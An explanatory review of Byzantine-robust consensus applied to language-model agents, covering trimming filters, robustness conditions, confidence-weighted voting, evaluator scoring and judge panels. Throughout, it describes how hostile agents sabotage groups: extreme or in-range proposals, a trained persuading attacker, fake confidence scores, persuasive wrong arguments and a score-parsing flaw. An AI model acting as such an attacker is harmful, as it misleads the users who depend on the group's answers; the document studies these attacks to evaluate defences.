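Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, study a complete network, in which every node can send messages to every other. Each honest node must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entries for honest nodes must be correct. The nodes can then apply one formula to the list, such as the median, and get identical results. Pease and colleagues prove that N nodes can always achieve this with B Byzantine nodes among them if, and only if,

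N ≥ 3B + 1.

Three nodes cannot guarantee agreement if one of them lies. Suppose node C tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that its value is 2. B then tells A that C said 2. A cannot tell whether C lied to one of them or B is lying about what C said.

Four nodes can solve the problem in two rounds if at most one of them lies. Each node first sends its value to the others, then passes on the values it received. Every node now has three reports of each other node's value, and it uses the majority, or a default if all three differ. If the sender is honest, at least two of the reports are correct. If the sender is the liar, the three honest nodes relay its messages truthfully, so they all hold the same three reports and choose the same value.

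With B liars, the general procedure takes B + 1 rounds. The limit disappears if nodes sign their messages with signatures that others cannot forge, because a liar then cannot misreport what an honest node told it.

The limit also disappears on a complete network if a liar must send everyone the same message, as the hostile agents do in the experiments below. All honest agents then see the same N numbers, including their own, and would agree after one round if each adopted the median, however many attackers there were. A few lines of code could do this, so when language-model agents fail at the task, it is because they do not all apply the same rule.

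### Trimming filters

A trimming filter avoids the relaying procedure, which needs many messages and a complete network. In each round, a node sorts the values it receives, drops the F highest and the F lowest, and averages the rest with its own. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, trace this idea to work on complete networks, which grew into the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family. Their version, W-MSR, allows unequal weights and works on many incomplete networks. R-DLMSAW, the diffusion defence that discards F neighbours, descends from these filters.

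Hostile values can survive the filter, but only if they lie between the lowest and highest honest values. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives the argument. Any values above the highest honest value are hostile, so there are at most F of them and the filter drops them all. The same is true of values below the lowest honest value.

### Which networks are robust enough

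On an incomplete network, trimming can stop honest nodes from agreeing even if nobody attacks. Suppose eight honest nodes form two groups of four. Nodes in the same group are all linked, and each node has one link to the other group. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 10. With F = 1, a node in the first group receives 0, 0, 0 and 10. It drops the 10 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. The second group stays at 10 for the same reason.

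This network is well connected by the traditional measure, since an attacker would have to remove four nodes to split it. LeBlanc and colleagues show that this measure is inadequate for trimming and replace it with robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group.

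In the example, no node has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the network is only 1-robust. If each node had three links to the other group, the network would be 3-robust. A node in the first group would receive three zeros and three tens, the filter would keep two of the tens, and the groups would move toward each other.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that, under the F-local bound, trimming works on every (2F + 1)-robust network, but for every F it fails on some 2F-robust network. *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026) relies on the same robustness condition for a filter that weights the surviving values by trust. However, *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that verifying the robustness of a given network is coNP-complete, so in practice a designer can check every case only on small networks.

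### Qwen3 agents without a filter

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a short justification and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

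Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% of runs, even though no hostile agents were present in either case. The warning also roughly doubled the time the agents needed.

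Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of hostile agents. They report that success collapsed with even one hostile agent. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result.

An operator can at least see that a group has stalled and handle the failure in some other way. But the rules of the game may have contributed to the stalls. With three or four hostile agents, the two-thirds threshold requires all eight honest agents to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent can block the decision. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent: one passage required all agents to propose the same value, which a hostile agent can always prevent, while another required only the honest agents to match.

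### Llama agents with a trimming filter

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) add the filter. Their main experiment uses 15 honest agents on a complete network. The agents are built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and try to agree on an integer from 0 to 50 within a fixed number of rounds. They see only the numbers from the previous round and are instructed to move towards the bulk of the other proposals.

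The hostile agents have instructions to keep the honest agents' numbers apart. Some propose numbers near the top of the scale, and others propose numbers near the bottom. When the filter is on, software removes the B lowest and B highest numbers from the list before an honest agent reads it, where B is the true number of hostile agents. The honest agent then chooses its next number freely.

With 15 honest agents, N is 15 + B, so the 3B + 1 condition holds for up to seven hostile agents. The unfiltered agents often failed well below that limit. The table shows how often they agreed in ten trials at each setting. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

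| Temperature | No attackers | 2 attackers | 2 attackers, filter | 4 attackers | 4 attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More rounds did not help the unfiltered agents. With six attackers, they failed in all 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a suitable algorithm exists. Anand and Pappas point out that an agent following a prompt may not behave like that algorithm.

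The filter also kept working with more than seven attackers. Anand and Pappas explain that beyond this limit some attacker could defeat the group, but not every attacker will. Another reason is that these attackers sent every node the same number, whereas the impossibility proof needs a liar that tells different nodes different things.

### Too large a value of F, and an incomplete network

A designer rarely knows the number of attackers, so Anand and Pappas also had the filter drop six numbers from each end when there were no attackers, two or four. The filtered agents agreed in all 30 trials. Without the filter, agents agreed in 60% of trials with no attackers, 30% with two and 20% with four.

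The filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% even when there were no attackers. Dropping six numbers from each end of a list of about 15 leaves only two or three, all close to the middle, so an agent has little left to decide. Part of the filter's benefit therefore comes from simplifying the task, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered agents overstates how much the filter protects against attackers.

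Dropping too many neighbours makes a diffusion node less accurate, but it does no harm in the number game, because any number the agents agree on counts as a success.

Anand and Pappas also tested an incomplete network. They checked every way of dividing its nodes and confirmed that it met the theoretical condition for up to four attackers but not for five. With up to four attackers, the agents mostly agreed without the filter and did at least as well with it, though the improvement was small. With more than four, they agreed less often.

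They suggest that this densely linked network was already robust, which left the filter little to improve. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where unfiltered agents did badly on a complete network, the most robust network of its size. The agents on the incomplete network may have done better because each had fewer numbers to read, but the experiment does not test this. It also provides little evidence about truly sparse networks, where trimming is most likely to get stuck.

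### How strong the evidence for the filter is

Each of these results comes from only ten trials. An observed 10% is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%, and an observed 100% with a true rate as low as about 72%. These ranges do not overlap, so the filter almost certainly helped. But the 10% was the lowest result among five batches with two attackers and no filter. The other four, some of which ran for more rounds, succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. Across all five batches, the agents agreed in 17 of 50 trials, or 34%.

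The larger weakness is that the hostile agents were told to propose numbers near the ends of the scale, which a trimming filter removes. They did not know that the honest agents used such a filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. The experiment is good evidence that trimming stops crude attacks on small models, but it does not test an attacker that adapts. In most of the earlier cases, the result depended on how the defense handled such an attacker.

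### A trained attacker

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. Three honest agents built on Qwen3.5-9B and one hostile agent choose positions from 0 to 20. The honest agents succeed if they all reach the same position within ten rounds. One honest agent is instructed to be stubborn, one to be easily influenced and one to be neutral. The agents send short messages along with their positions.

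The hostile agent is a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Ju and colleagues trained it by trial and error against a model that imitates the honest agents, rewarding it when those agents failed to agree. They then compared it with simpler attackers, running 1,000 games with each attacker. The filter drops the highest and lowest of the three positions an honest agent receives, and the messages that came with them.

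| Attacker | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | Not tested |
| Random positions | 30% | 66% |
| Extreme positions | 24% | 37% |
| Untrained model told to prevent agreement | 32% | 47% |
| Trained model | 14% | 23% |

The filter helped against every attacker, but with the trained one the honest agents still agreed only half as often as they did with no attack and no filter. Ju and colleagues trained this attacker on an undefended group. An attacker trained against the filter might do even better, but they did not test one.

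The result for extreme positions is surprising, because the filter should remove nearly all of them. The group's small size may explain it. Suppose the honest agents are at 4, 10 and 16 and the attacker is at 20. After trimming, the agents at 4 and 10 each see only the 16, while the agent at 16 sees only the 10. If the agents at 10 and 16 each move to the position they see, they swap places. The filter removes the attacker's position, but that position still determines which honest positions remain after trimming.

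In the standard theory, a node averages the remaining values, which rules out such swaps and keeps honest values inside their starting range. Neither experiment enforces this averaging, so the guarantee does not apply to them. A designer could restore the guarantee by having software compute the next number, but then the language model would no longer make the decision.

### Larger models and other networks

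The poor results without attackers do not hold for all models. Ju and colleagues repeated the game, without a filter, on six other open models, and five of them agreed in more than 92% of games when nobody attacked. But against the same trained attacker, agreement fell from 96% to 21% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 92% to 29% for Mistral-Small-24B, though only from 94% to 75% for Gemma-3-12B. A model's ability to coordinate with honest partners is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attack.

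More rounds did not solve the problem either. In groups of four to eight honest Qwen3.5-9B agents, 62% to 66% of games with an attacker had still not ended in agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 36% to 48% of games without one.

The attacker's effect depended heavily on its place in the network. At the centre of a star, where all messages pass through it, the attacker cut agreement from 24% to 2%. When the attacker was at the edge of a star and a stubborn honest agent was at the centre, agreement rose from 80% to 88%. A steering attacker in a diffusion network also gains most from a position next to many honest nodes.

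The models in these number games have at most 32 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might work out that everyone should take the median, and do so consistently. The nearest test with larger commercial models uses a different game. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) had groups of four agents, some of them built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, announce a word and then choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. The stag hunt succeeds only if all four choose it. One hostile agent that announced "stag" and always chose the hare reduced group success to zero, but this is not evidence about the models, because the rules guarantee that result.

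In a more relevant test, El Mir and colleagues used a group of four open models with no hostile agent and let each agent see only two of the other three agents' messages. When the agents were told about this limit, all four cooperated in just 5% of rounds. When they were not told, and the number of players was also removed from the instructions, all four cooperated in every round. As with the warning about hostile agents in the Qwen3 experiment, information that should make agents careful can prevent agreement even without an attack.

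### Agreement is different from correctness

Anand and Pappas count a run as a success if all honest agents hold the same number at the end, even if it is an attacker's number. Berdoz and colleagues also require the number to be an honest agent's starting value, but those values are random and none of them is correct.

The classical guarantee is also weak when the honest starting values are widely spread. LeBlanc and colleagues require the final value to lie within the range of those values. They argue that this is reasonable when honest sensors measure nearly the same thing, because any value in a narrow range is then a good estimate. But when 15 honest numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 50, their range covers about 88% of the scale on average, so an attacker could choose almost any result without breaking the guarantee.

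Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found the same problem with written arguments, which they converted into vectors to compare. The honest agents' arguments were so spread out that misleading ones fell within their range, so Xu and colleagues conclude that being in that range certifies almost nothing.

Trimming can even remove the right answer. Suppose 15 honest agents each calculate a quantity whose true value is 42. Twelve make the same mistake and get 40, and three get 42. A filter that drops the three highest and three lowest numbers discards every 42, and the group agrees on 40. Agents built on the same model may well share mistakes, so agreement among many of them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sensors.

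In the number game, an agent cannot check a neighbour's value the way a diffusion node can check an estimate against its own measurements, or the way an agent answering a factual question can sometimes check a neighbour's reasoning. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts trimming to written answers by having each agent score the answers it receives, so the filter depends on the receiver's judgement, not numerical order.

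## Language-model agents scoring each other's answers

A trimming filter works on numbers because software can sort them. Written answers have no natural order, and no simple formula measures how far apart two arguments are. A method that filters written answers therefore needs another error signal. In CP-WBFT the sender produces this signal, in DecentLLMs separate evaluators produce it, and in Self-Anchored Consensus each agent scores the answers it receives.

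### Confidence reported by the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). It gives more influence to more confident agents, on the theory that a language model often has some internal indication of whether its answer is right.

The method measures confidence with one of two probes. With the prompt-level probe, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The hidden-level probe uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It averages them over the whole answer at one layer, compresses them from about 4,096 numbers to 256, and feeds them to a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct. On school maths problems, this classifier was right about 85% of the time.

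Both probes feed the same rule. Each agent first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

The rule averages confidence instead of adding it up, so one agent that reports 1.0 beats six that report 0.95. On a complete network, each of the six would adopt the more confident agent's answer before the final count.

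The hidden-level probe is harder to fake than a stated number only if a trusted operator runs every agent's model and reads its activations, because an attacker that runs its own model can report any value.

### Six weak models out of seven

In the AAAI version, published in March 2026, Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT performs well even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. Classical methods tolerate less than a third. With the hidden-level probe on a complete network, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100%, both on maths problems and on a task about which requests are safe to answer.

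However, the six faulty agents were impaired rather than Byzantine, since none was trying to deceive anyone. They ran Llama 3, while the honest agent ran the newer Llama 3.1, and the confidence scores came from their real activations.

The questions also favoured the method. Zheng and colleagues used ten per task, chosen so that the stronger model was right and the weaker one wrong, which is why the starting accuracy is exactly one in seven. The probe only had to assign higher confidence to the one right answer than to the six wrong ones.

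The prompt-level probe did less well. It was tested with one honest agent running GPT-4o-mini and six faulty ones running GPT-3.5-turbo. On a complete network, average accuracy on maths rose from 70% to 90%, but for the average to start at 70%, the faulty agents must already have been right at least 65% of the time. On the safety task, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and in a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre it fell from 17% to 4%.

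These results provide some evidence that a model's activations indicate whether its answer is right, but none about an agent that lies about its confidence.

### Scores from separate evaluators

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, have other agents score each answer instead of its sender. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question without seeing each other's work. Separate evaluator agents then give every answer five scores from 0 (worst) to 20 (best), for problems such as contradicting known facts, inventing facts and faulty logic.

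Each evaluator gives each answer a list of five scores, and the system combines the evaluators' lists using the geometric median, a robust average. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score. The method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and that messages arrive within a known time.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park estimate that methods in which the group votes on one leader's proposal would have got 64 or 50 right, depending on the number of votes required. For both estimates, they assumed where the leader's answer would rank among all the answers, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a direct test.

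The scoring depends on the evaluators' competence, as one worked example shows. Ten workers answered a question, and eight honest evaluators and one Byzantine evaluator scored the answers. The winning answer was correct and scored 88.2 out of 100, but a wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of two correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. One honest evaluator, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave that wrong answer 100. The geometric median limits the influence of a few lying evaluators, but it can't correct a mistake that most honest evaluators share.

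Jo and Park then added more Byzantine evaluators, which gave the Byzantine worker full marks and every other worker zero. The system still chose a correct answer with six of these evaluators, but with seven it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, even though the eight honest evaluators were still a majority. That majority kept the false scores from moving the geometric median very far, but even a limited shift can change which answer ranks first.

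The Byzantine answers were also easy to recognise because they contained advertisements or randomly altered numbers. Honest evaluators gave them low scores, which made the false scores easier to outweigh. Jo and Park acknowledge that Byzantine answers would be a harder case if honest evaluators rated them highly.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues, replaces reported confidence with receiver-side scores. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. In each of T rounds, it then does the following:

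1. It exchanges current answers with its neighbours.
2. It has its own language model score each answer it receives from 0 to 1. The prompt asks the model to solve the problem independently before judging the proposed answer.
3. It finds the neighbours whose answers scored below its own and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers and their scores, and asks for a new answer. The prompt recommends answers with higher scores but lets the agent keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

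With n agents, this takes

n(1 + 2T)

calls to a language model. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two per round, one to score all the answers it received and one to write a new answer. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once and software took the majority.

The network must be (F + 1)-robust, in the sense used for trimming filters. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one remains after filtering, and the remaining links still connect some agent to all the others. Trimming needs (2F + 1)-robustness because it drops values from both ends of the list. With seven agents and F = 3, a complete network just meets the (F + 1) condition, but no network could meet the condition for trimming.

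### The comparison with seven agents

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven agents. Most groups had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. They set F to 3, enough to cover the adversary and both weaker agents. The adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1.0.

The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after six rounds on a complete network. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

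| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500, all problems | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

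The averages include the adversaries, which are wrong by design, so the highest possible average is 85.7% with one adversary and 57.1% with three. A majority vote better reflects what a user would receive. On the 100 MATH problems, the majority of all seven agents was right 80% of the time under Self-Anchored Consensus and 43% under CP-WBFT. On the commonsense questions, the figures were 83.3% and 16.7%.

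This is strong evidence against trusting self-reported confidence. A single agent reporting a false confidence score ruined the group, although CP-WBFT had supposedly tolerated six faulty agents.

The evidence that the new method resists attackers is weaker. The attackers tested claimed a false confidence of 1.0, which is the ideal attack on CP-WBFT, but they sent answers to a different question, which are about the easiest for a receiver to reject. Lee and colleagues list testing only this type of adversary as a limitation. On the maths problems, agents also exchanged little more than final numbers, so an attacker had hardly any room to argue for a wrong answer.

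The unchanged 69.5% on commonsense questions depends partly on when the experiment stopped. The strong agents' accuracy moved between about 67% and 83% over the six rounds. If the experiment had ended after the fifth round, the average for all seven agents would have been about 62%. With only 30 questions, some of this variation is probably chance.

### Testing the parallel with loss-based weights

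Self-Anchored Consensus resembles the loss-based rule for diffusion. In both, the receiver judges each message itself, compares it with its own answer and never discards that answer. The loss-based rule guarantees that a node does no worse than it would alone, so it matters whether Self-Anchored Consensus has a similar guarantee.

Self-Anchored Consensus guarantees that every neighbour's answer a reliable agent keeps after filtering scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. The argument is the same as for trimming filters, but applied only to the low end of the scores.

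Suppose F = 1 and an agent scores its own correct answer 0.8. Three honest neighbours also answer correctly, but their explanations vary in clarity, so their answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. An attacker's polished wrong answer scores 0.95. The agent drops the honest answer that scored 0.6 and keeps the attacker's. The guarantee still holds, even though the next prompt lists answers from highest to lowest score and so puts the wrong one first.

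A diffusion node scores an estimate against measurements that its neighbours did not supply, but a language model has to read the attacker's text to score it, so the text can influence the score. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested this by adding persuasive language to incorrect maths solutions. All 14 judge models often gave these solutions higher scores. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. In the DecentLLMs example, an increase of that size would lift the wrong answer from 83.0 to about 86.5, enough for second place but not for first.

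The software that reads the scores also has a smaller weakness. It takes the first number in the model's reply and caps it at 1, so a reply that began with "Step 1" would count as a perfect score.

An agent that solves a problem wrongly may also make the same error when it checks its neighbours' answers, and so give itself a high score and discard the correct answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A diffusion node with noisy data can take more measurements, but asking a model the same question again does not help much if its mistake is systematic.

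The last difference is in how the messages are combined. The loss-based theorem relies on convexity, which has no equivalent for written answers, so a model that reads several good answers can still write a bad one. In the experiments on a complete network, the strong agents did better than working alone on MATH-500, where their accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but worse on AIME, where it fell from 74% to 67%, and on HMMT, where it fell from 100% to 93%. Receiver-side scoring can therefore help, but without the theorem's guarantee that a node does no worse than it would alone.

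### How often agents accept wrong arguments

How much this matters in practice depends on how easily language models accept bad arguments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, a correct earlier answer and a message from one peer supporting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
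|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer with generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer with plausible reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models switched most often when the message gave plausible reasoning. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to switch than a bare claim did, but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, so some models do detect an empty argument. The switching rates are too high to represent ordinary discussions, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

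Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested an attacker in a full debate, where three agents answered hard maths problems and revised their answers over several rounds. Three Llama-3.1-70B agents ended with 42% accuracy. When an honest gpt-oss-120b agent replaced one of them, the two remaining Llama agents reached 71%. When the replacement argued for a plausible wrong number instead, their accuracy was 22%.

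Stronger models resisted better, though not always. Nilayam and colleagues also measured, among problems that all honest agents had initially answered correctly, the share where at least one of those agents ended up wrong. With an adversary built on the same model as the honest agents, this share rose from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama. For GPT-4.1, it hardly changed on maths problems, from 8.7% to 9.1%, but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science problems.

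With the adversary still present, replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent cut the share from 30.8% to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that mixing models can be a defence. That is plausible, but the new agent is one of the two whose answers they count, so part of the improvement may simply be because gpt-oss-120b is harder to mislead than Llama.

Agents also abandon correct answers when nobody is attacking. *SLMJury* reports a case in which small models gave up the correct answer in 35% to 40% of initial disagreements. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the Ministral model gave up 70% of its correct answers on one set of hard maths problems after reading its peers' reasoning. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that telling agents that only correct answers earn a payoff did not significantly reduce such changes.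 Debate can also help. When *CRAwDAD* (2025) paired Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 on questions about cause and effect, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong.

Making agents more stubborn is therefore not a simple solution. In ordinary exchanges among five GPT-4o agents, Hao and colleagues counted 960 cases in which an agent switched to a peer's answer even though its own answer had been stable when it reconsidered alone. Of these switches, 295 went from right to wrong and 349 from wrong to right. When the researchers encouraged independent thinking in the agents most likely to switch, both kinds of change became less common, and accuracy did not measurably improve. They conclude that a practical defence needs a separate way to tell whether an answer is correct.

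### What makes a message persuasive

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured separately how a peer's reasoning and its final answer changed the odds that an agent preferred the peer's answer to its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8 and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. An experiment in which agents exchange little more than final numbers therefore leaves out much of what an attacker could use.

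The odds that a peer influenced an agent were also 1.8 to 6.7 times as high, depending on the model, when the peer was described as having a strong track record rather than a poor one. Self-Anchored Consensus shows each agent a reliability score beside every answer. If agents respond to these scores as they do to track records, a wrong answer with a high score would gain influence from both its argument and its score.

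Another result favours Self-Anchored Consensus, which shows an agent its own answer at every round. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's text as the agent's own previous answer, the odds moved towards that text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Seeing its own answer therefore probably helps an agent resist its neighbours, but it would also help a mistaken agent resist correction.

Repeated exchange has a further cost for any method that assumes an honest majority. If ρ is the correlation between three agents' chances of being correct, a majority vote among them corrects errors about as well as a vote among

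3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent agents. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they had first disagreed, Batra and colleagues found that three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones. Agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In shorter debates of three rounds, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than when they reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Workers in DecentLLMs avoid this loss because they never see each other's answers.

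### Questions without a checkable answer

Self-Anchored Consensus assumes that every question has one correct answer. This is not true of many tasks people might give a group of agents, such as choosing a policy or weighing two moral claims. On such tasks, a correctness score has no clear meaning, and the agent may actually be scoring how much it likes the argument.

There is less evidence about such questions, and it is mixed. Batra and colleagues found that reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of a peer's influence on questions about values, about the same as on factual questions. But *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that agents rarely changed their minds. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 political and social questions, using models that included GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. At the end of a debate, agents still held their initial position in 92% to 97%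 of comparisons, even though Qian had instructed them to be hostile in some turns.

The two results are compatible. Batra and colleagues measured how far a message shifted an agent's preference, and a preference can shift a good deal without changing the final choice. Qian's models were also different and mostly larger. None of Qian's agents was an attacker with a fixed goal, so their stable opinions are only weak evidence that they would resist one.

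Even a successful attack is hard to identify on such questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that decide hard legal questions, and notes that there is no ground truth to test their decisions against. An operator could run the same case with and without a suspect agent to see whether the decision changes, but an honest agent with a good argument would change it too.

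## Panels of language-model judges and learned credibility scores

When nobody can check an answer directly, developers often have several language models rate it and then average the ratings. Because the ratings are numbers, robust averages can combine them too. Another design tracks how well each agent has answered past questions and gives more weight to those with better records.

### Panels that rate answers with numbers

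*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels in which each judge reads a question and a response, then rates the response on attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's ratings form a short vector, and the panel usually reports the plain average of these vectors.

Robust averages transfer to this task more directly than to the earlier ones. All judges rate the same response on the same scale, so the distance between two ratings has a clear meaning. Software combines the ratings, so no model can ignore the rule the way agents could in the number game. The vectors have at most five entries, so errors that grow with the number of dimensions stay small. The panel votes only once, whereas in diffusion a small distortion can build up over many rounds.

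Acharya and colleagues assume that judge i usually gives ratings that are right on average, but with probability αᵢ gives ratings from some arbitrary distribution. These could be near-maximum scores for every response, or numbers far off the scale. One such failure occurs when software cannot read a judge's output and records zeros. This happened to 0.6% of ratings on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time on one set of samples.

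If y is the true rating and μᵢ is judge i's average rating when it fails, the plain average of N judges is off by

(1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ (μᵢ − y).

A single judge that always fails can move the average of N judges' ratings by any amount B by giving ratings that are N·B too high. Adding judges does not prevent this, because the bad judge can inflate its ratings further.

The error is unlimited only if the software accepts scores that are off the scale. With a range check and a scale from 0 to 4, one judge on a panel of three can move the average by at most 1.33, which is still enough to change many rankings.

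### What the geometric median guarantees

Like DecentLLMs, RoPoLL combines the ratings with the geometric median, which needs no estimate of how many judges are bad. If α is the average failure rate, the main theorem limits its error to

ρ (1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2). Here ρ is a radius around the true rating that should contain most of the competent judges' ratings, and β is an allowance for bad luck.

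With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the error is at most about 1.1ρ, but the guaranteed probability that this bound holds reaches 95% only with 150 judges. The experiments used panels of three, for which that probability is always below a third. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that no argument of this kind can give a strong guarantee for such small panels.

A lemma in the proof is more useful here. If two of three judges' ratings are within a distance r of the true rating, the geometric median is within about 1.15r of it, wherever the third rating lies and even if the third judge has seen the other two. If two judges are bad, the lemma gives no protection.

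The theorem's error bound does not shrink as the panel grows. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Acharya and colleagues give a rate that does shrink, in proportion to √(d/N) for d attributes and N judges, but the theorem in the longer version does not establish it. They also prove in that version that no method can remove the error entirely by adding judges if a fixed share of ratings is corrupt.

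### Experiments with three judges

Acharya and colleagues used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and three collections of rated responses. They replaced up to 50% of individual ratings at random.

| Replacement rating | Plain average compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
| All zeros, or the true rating reversed | Errors within about 0.3 of each other |
| Each attribute at the top or bottom of the scale, at random | 1.45 against 1.18, with 30% replaced |
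| Numbers far off the scale | 4,951 against 9.2, with 40% replaced |

The last row shows the largest gap but matters least in practice. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, so an estimate with an error of 9.2 is also useless, and a range check would beat both methods. The geometric median did badly because when 40% of ratings are replaced, at least two of the three ratings are false in 35% of cases.

The result with random extremes is better evidence, because those ratings would pass a range check. The same three judges, with 38 billion parameters in total, also had a lower error than a single judge with 675 billion, whose error was 1.55. But 30% of the large judge's ratings were replaced as well, and there were no other judges' ratings to offset the false ones, so the comparison shows the value of having several judges but is little evidence about the effect of model size.

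Without corruption, using the geometric median for robustness raised error by at most 6.4% over the plain average. The plain average also did slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased.

None of the false ratings were chosen to produce a particular result. If a judge added half a point to its rating of every response from one company, the biased ratings would often fall within the honest judges' spread, and the geometric median would limit the judge's influence but not remove it.

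### Weights learned from past answers

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score, starting at 0.5. After each question, a separate model, GPT-4o mini, judges the team's answer and sets a reward r between −1 and 1. It also reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution c to the answer. The score then changes as follows:

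new score = old score × (1 + η·c·r),

where η is a learning rate. Agents gain credibility by contributing to good answers and lose it by contributing to bad ones. For the next question, a trusted coordinator model sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

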